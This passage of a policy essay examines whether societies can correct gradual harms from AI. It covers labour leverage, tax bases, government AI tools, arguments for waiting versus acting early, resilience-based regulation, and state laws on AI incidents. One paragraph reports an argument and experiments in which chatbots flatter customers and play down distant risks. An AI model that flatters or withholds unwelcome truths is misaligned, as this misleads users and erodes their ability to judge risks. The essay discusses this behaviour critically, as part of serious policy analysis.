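Unions could lose leverage while most of their members still have jobs, because an employer only needs AI to keep the most urgent work going for the few months a strike might last. Sharma and colleagues add that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the humans in those teams mostly defer to the AI, important work could gradually stop reflecting what people value before anyone loses a job.

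Taxes would take longer. Suppose a government's only taxes are 40 percent on income from work and 20 percent on income from capital. These rates are invented, but most European countries do tax labour more heavily than capital. The table shows what happens as the workers' share of national income falls.

| Workers' share of national income | Tax revenue per 100 euros of income | Share of revenue that workers pay |
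|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 32 euros | 75 percent |
| 33 percent | 27 euros | 50 percent |
| 10 percent | 22 euros | 18 percent |

Workers would pay more than half of the taxes until their share of income fell to a third. But as that share fell, revenue would shrink relative to the economy, so the government would probably want to tax capital more. If it raised the tax rate on capital to 40 percent, the same as the rate on labor, workers would stop paying most of the taxes once their share of income fell below half. The increase would protect public services, but it would also make the government less dependent on its workers sooner.

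Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled the early part of this process for the European Union in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. Output grows by 12 percent, but the deficit worsens by nearly one percent of GDP because income moves from labour to capital. This assumes that public services grow with demand. If governments hold services fixed, the deficit improves by 1.5 points.

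In the model, a moderately automated European country that kept up its services would be short of money, unlike an oil state, and would still rely heavily on its workers' taxes. A rise in unemployment, which the model leaves out, would make the shortage worse.

Wages might rise at first. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that labour's share of income in twelve industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise wages, so technology that reduced the share could raise pay. In an illustrative projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow for a while and then collapse before AI can do every task. So rising pay would be poor evidence that people were keeping their influence.

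Armies could be the exception to this slow timetable. A government needs only enough reliable force to control its capital and a few other cities, and it might automate that force long before it automates the economy.

The process has barely started by most of these measures. The payroll data show no economy-wide job losses, and workers still pay most of the income taxes in rich democracies. Kulveit and colleagues are forecasting a world with much more capable AI, so today's figures can't refute their forecast, but the figures also don't yet show institutions becoming less responsive to people.

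### AI in the hands of the correctors

AI can also help people look for harms. Sharma and colleagues could study 1.5 million conversations only because AI models read them. In 2025 the Scottish government used Consult, an AI tool built by British civil servants, to sort the responses of more than 2,000 people to a consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures. The tool found nearly the same themes as officials did. An agency that can read everything the public sends it has a better chance of spotting a slow harm. A local newspaper with two reporters could use AI to search court records, which once took a team.

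Companies can use the same tools to send an agency thousands of plausible comments, or to draft amendments faster than legislators can read them. These institutions gain an advantage only if their tools are as good as the industry's, and they will often have to buy those tools from the industry.

Officials must also be able to tell when the tools are wrong. Kulveit and colleagues warn that officials may end up needing more AI to review AI decisions. The Scottish officials could judge Consult because they checked its work against their own. A later government that dropped the check to save money would not know if the tool began to miss important complaints.

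## Is it reasonable to wait and respond to problems as they appear?

The Scottish officials could check Consult against their own work because they still knew how to do that work. Setting up such checks before anyone needs them takes money and people. Tom Davidson thinks people who worry about AI should put most of their effort elsewhere for now.

### Davidson's case for waiting

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson gives three reasons for waiting: people will understand a gradual loss of influence better once it is under way, they will have more powerful AI to help them, and they will have a growing incentive to stop it. Few researchers work on AI's dangers, so working on gradual harms leaves them less time to work on preventing takeovers and coups, which he considers more urgent. He doesn't advise ignoring gradual harms, and agreed in the comments that they will be worth attention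 while they are happening.

His most persuasive reason for waiting is that we will understand the problems better later. A planner who tried to write rules for motorways in 1905 would have wasted her time, and detailed plans for a state run by AI may be no more useful now. But that later understanding depends on records that someone has to start keeping early, such as measurements of how well doctors work without AI.

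Davidson imagines millions of very capable AI systems working for years on whatever problems remain. A commenter asked why, in that case, political leaders so often listen to bad advisers today. Davidson conceded that even if AI advisers would warn people who were about to die, they might not warn people enough about a future that was much worse than it could have been.

Davidson also made the strongest case he could against his own view. In it, customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so companies stop offering truthful answers on some subjects and cut research into what people are losing. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still doubted it, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. The experiments on flattery support the claim about customers, since participants rated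 the flattering chatbot as more trustworthy.

The incentive to act may become strong only when it is too late, because workers whom AI has replaced can no longer apply pressure by striking. And if a few people kept power, as Davidson expects, the people best placed to stop the process would be those who had gained from it.

His advice also leaves open when to stop waiting. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that the process had already begun, and gave the AI arms race as an example. Unlike a coup, a slow harm has no date, so anyone who puts off work on one needs to say in advance what would change their mind. For instance, a medical regulator could decide to act once a tenth of hospitals had no doctor who could read a scan without AI.

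The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues for addressing AI risks early. The project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to improve itself and surpasses people within a few years. Its members list four problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled: climate change, the American national debt, antibiotic-resistant bacteria and unaffordable housing. They accept that distant risks are harder to foresee and that early work on them succeeds less often. The list is selective, since people forget the problems that went away. But all four problems grew slowly and visibly, and experts understood them for decades, yet that was not enough to make governments act.

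Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* examines which preparations for very rapid AI progress can safely wait. It recommends starting early on designing institutions for new areas of government and on improving people's understanding, so that decision-makers need less time to catch up later. These steps shorten the delay in the earlier calculation instead of trying to predict the harm.

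An invented example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose there is one chance in four that a new AI product does serious slow harm.

- Restricting it now costs 10 in lost benefits, whether or not the harm is real.
- Doing nothing costs 60 if the harm is real, or 15 on average.
- Monitoring costs 1. If the monitors find harm, people restrict the product then, which costs 10, and have already suffered damage of 10. The average cost is 1 + ¼ × 20 = 6.

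Monitoring and then responding has the lowest expected loss if the harm can still be reversed when the results arrive. If the harm locks in before then, the expected loss from monitoring is 1 + ¼ × 60 = 16, and restricting the product at once becomes the best choice. Waiting is therefore reasonable in the first case, as long as someone is measuring the harm. Waiting without measuring is worse than monitoring in the first case and worse than restriction in both.

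### Four ways to govern a new technology

In *Resilience*, the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017) sort ways of governing a new technology by whether they operate before or after harm occurs and whether they tend to permit or prohibit.

| Approach | Before or after harm | How it works | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before, permissive | Estimate the danger and reduce it to an acceptable level | A new chemical |
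| Precaution | Before, prohibitive | Restrict the technology until somebody shows that it is safe | Making a flu virus more contagious |
| Liability | After, prohibitive | Make whoever caused the harm pay for it | A self-driving car accident |
| Resilience | After, permissive | Allow the technology, watch it, and be ready to limit damage and recover | Artificial intelligence |

Risk analysis, precaution and liability each have a weakness. Risk analysis needs data that new technologies lack, and even for well-studied pollutants such as dioxins, different assumptions have produced estimates that differ by a factor of 1,600. Precaution usually ignores the harm people suffer from not having a technology. Liability requires proof of who caused what. Marchant and Stevens imagine someone whose lungs are damaged by carbon nanotubes, tiny fibres that many companies use. She would have to identify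 the company responsible, prove causation without any human studies, and sue within the legal time limit even though the illness might take decades to appear. A chatbot user who had drifted away from her friends would face the same obstacles if she sued.

Narayanan and Kapoor adopt this scheme in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agree that nobody can reliably identify AI's risks before people use it, which counts against risk analysis and precaution. They think liability works better, but that uncertainty about causation limits it and fear of lawsuits could hold back useful products. They therefore choose resilience as their main strategy.

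They divide resilience policies into four groups and recommend three of them whatever happens with AI. One protects the foundations of democracy, such as the free press and fair labour markets. Another builds capacity, for example by hiring technical experts into government and funding research on risks. A third creates defences such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They are more cautious about the fourth group, which includes releasing models for anyone to download, because it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

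Choosing resilience still requires acting early. Marchant and Stevens point out that people use resilience measures after harm occurs but usually have to plan them beforehand, as a power company does when it installs backup lines. They also think the case for restricting a technology in advance is much stronger when its dangers are likely to be serious and irreversible. They placed AI under resilience in 2017 because they considered the danger from superintelligence diffuse and distant, but fewer people would call it distant now.

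Resilience also suits gradual harms less well than sudden ones. A power company knows when a storm has cut off its customers and can judge its performance by how many homes lost power and how quickly it reconnected them. Nobody gets such a signal when a profession loses a skill. A "kill switch", another tool on Marchant and Stevens's list, is useful against a misbehaving system but not against one that millions of people enjoy. The tools on their list that best suit slow harms operate on a schedule, such as compulsory reviews every few years, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and monitoring of products after they go on sale.

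### Why governments put off preparing

Narayanan and Kapoor blame weak policymaking for the low investment in resilience. In their 2026 essay on government intervention for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that restricting a few AI companies is a tempting alternative because it is much simpler than getting many public bodies to cooperate. A president can sometimes impose restrictions alone, and people find it morally satisfying to put the burden on the companies that created the risk. Voters also tend to reward relief over prevention, which adds to the problem.

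Existing law also makes it hard to adjust policy as evidence comes in. IRGC's *Advancing Resilience through Law* (2018) explains that agencies in most countries must follow slow and burdensome procedures every time they change a policy. Scholars have proposed more flexible systems, but governments have generally not adopted them. Many regulators therefore lack the power to adapt quickly to AI's slow harms.

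Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments that delay investing in resilience will end up resorting to emergency restrictions that are more onerous and less effective. This gives even people who dislike regulation a reason to prepare early.

### When confidence weakens correction

The people behind past corrections, such as Lucy Deane, Clair Patterson and the campaigners for factory reform, did not assume that the problem would take care of itself. They were alarmed and worked for change, often for decades, so the historical record cannot show what would have happened if they had taken earlier corrections as a reason to wait.

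The more people trust a society to correct its mistakes, the fewer of them may work to correct them. Each person can also reason that somebody else will.

In *The Confidence Trap*, the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman (2013) takes from Tocqueville the idea that democracies make more mistakes than other governments but don't get stuck with them. Democracy therefore always looks worse from day to day than it turns out to be in the long run. Citizens who learn this may become impatient for the benefits, or complacent because they expect things to come right. Runciman argues that established democracies are caught in a trap because they cannot survive without their citizens' confidence, but that confidence also keeps citizens from seeing new dangers.

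He traces the pattern through seven separate years of crisis between 1918 and 2008. In early 1918, many commentators thought that Germany's military rulers would beat the squabbling democracies. He argues that the democracies won because they could admit mistakes and change course, but that this same flexibility led them to move on to other things before they had secured the peace. In 1974, with inflation high and oil expensive, newspapers predicted the end of democracy in the West. Fifteen years later, communist governments collapsed instead, partly under debts they had taken on in response to the same crisis.

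Each escape made the next danger easier to dismiss. In the Prospect interview *Crisis, what crisis*, Runciman calls this moral hazard, in which people take bigger risks because they think they are protected from the results. His example is Alan Greenspan, who ran the US central bank from 1987 to 2006. The stock market crashed soon after Greenspan took over but recovered within months, and Runciman thinks this taught him that such shocks pass. In 2008, banks worldwide came close to collapse.

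Runciman's account has weaknesses as evidence. He chose the years himself and, according to the review *Flirting with Disaster*, calls the selection somewhat arbitrary. He also covers only countries where democracy had become secure, which leaves out Germany in 1933, so the survival he finds is partly a result of how he chose his cases. Seven cases can't establish that confidence caused the complacency. Greenspan's belief in markets, for example, may have mattered more than anything he learned in 1987.

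Runciman thinks democracies drift into trouble but recognize the danger just in time because they have a free press, courts and elections to warn them. He doubts that this will work for climate change, because the delay between cause and effect is so long that people may notice about fifteen years too late. The harm from no longer teaching a skill could take similarly long to appear. Runciman also thinks other dangers, such as financial panics, now move too fast, leaving only hours to respond.

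Public confidence that problems will be corrected might do little damage if a few determined people ignore it, as Patterson did. But Patterson needed a laboratory and money. Davidson's post addresses the small group of researchers and funders who might otherwise do or fund the early work on gradual harms, so its advice could matter more than public confidence does.

Despair can weaken correction too. People who think a loss of influence is inevitable have no more reason to campaign than people who think it is impossible, because neither group expects campaigning to change the result. Nobody seems to have measured how reading optimistic or pessimistic accounts of AI affects what people do about it, so the size of the reliance problem is unknown.

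### The cost of acting too soon

In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent an estimated 300 billion dollars or more repairing computers that might have misread the year 2000. Very little broke. Many people concluded that the repairs had been a waste, although engineers pointed out that they were the reason things worked. But some countries that had done much less also had few problems. A successful early response can look like a false alarm, which makes it hard to learn how much caution is right.

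Acting early on AI can deprive people of its benefits. A ban on companion chatbots would take away some people's only regular conversation, and if the chatbots turned out not to damage friendships, they would have lost it for nothing. Early rules can also lock in the wrong categories. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of laws that distinguish only between fully automated decisions and all others. Such a law would regulate a company with a good new way to supervise AI as strictly as one that didn't supervise it at all, so companies would have little reason to look for better methods.

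In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worry most about concentrated control. One way to guard against dangerous AI is nonproliferation, or limiting how many people and companies can have the most powerful systems, for example through licences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would leave fewer companies in the market, keep outside researchers from studying the best models, and expose everyone to the same weaknesses, as happened in the 2000s when computer worms spread through the many machines running Windows. If the gradual harm people fear is power collecting in a few hands, nonproliferation could speed it up.

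Emergency powers also tend to spread. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor see a recent warning in the government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of Claude.

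The AI Futures Project replies that real proposals mostly restrict large companies or rely on treaties between countries, and usually exempt openly shared software. It also doubts that spreading AI widely helps governments respond to surprises. It compares this to sanctions on terrorists, which a government could impose more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern sudden or hostile dangers, and much of the useful early action on slow harms restricts nobody.

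### What both camps would do now

In November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* set out what Narayanan and Kapoor agreed on with three members of the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change. They all wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, stronger safeguards for whistleblowers, and legal protection for outside researchers who probe AI systems. They also wanted governments to hire people who can follow the technology. They agreed that current AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that spreading AI through the economy was generally good, partly because people learn from using it.

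People who disagree so much about the future can agree on these measures because each would be useful in either future. However, the measures mostly concern the companies that build the most powerful models. A society that adopted them all would learn much more about the safety of those models, but little about how AI affects trainees, friendships or professional skill.

American state law covers part of the list. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and report safety incidents, and it protects employee whistleblowers, according to Center Forward (2026). Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses imminent danger, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation* (2026). Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*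 puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2026). An amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, but the two still differ on California's whistleblower provisions (IAPP, *The new frontier*). The New York law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

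Neither law was written for gradual harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Gradual harms don't happen in a single incident, so a company could contribute to a very large one without having to report it. An employee who discovered that a chatbot was making users more isolated would also struggle to fit her warning into the law's categories.

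The table lists five measures that would make the correction argument's assumptions more likely to hold, and gives the legal status of each in December 2026.

| Measure | How it would help | What exists in law | The gap for gradual harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | People see problems that companies would keep private | SB 53 in California; EU duties for the most powerful models; New York from January 2027 | Covers events, not trends |
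| Whistleblower protection | Staff can reveal what a company knows | SB 53; EU protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act | Covers mainly catastrophic risks or breaches of the law |
| Researchers' access to data | Outsiders can check a company's account | EU rules that give approved researchers data from very large online platforms and search engines | Written for social media and search; no general American equivalent |
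| Independent statistics | Voters and officials share the same facts | Official employment figures, and some state rules on reporting AI layoffs | No regular official measure of skills or dependence on chatbots |
| Sunset clauses | A bad rule or a temporary power ends unless legislators renew it | Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act has a general expiry date | Early restrictions can outlive their reasons |

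Some of these gaps would be easy to close. A legislature could require large chatbot companies to publish a yearly estimate of how many users show signs of dependence, using a method approved by outside researchers. OpenAI has already published a similar estimate for psychosis and mania, so this is technically possible. Companies would have to publish the estimate every year, even if no one had noticed a crisis.

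Sunset clauses would limit the downside of acting early on a harm that never comes, but they guarantee only a vote on whether to keep the rules. When the US Congress expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, it gave several of the new powers expiry dates. In 2006 it made most of them permanent, and the rest lapsed in 2020 after several extensions.

The reporting laws may not last. Cooley's *State AI Laws* (2026) reports that legislators had significantly changed or delayed many of the previous few years' state laws before companies had to comply. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override some of the state laws with a national law.
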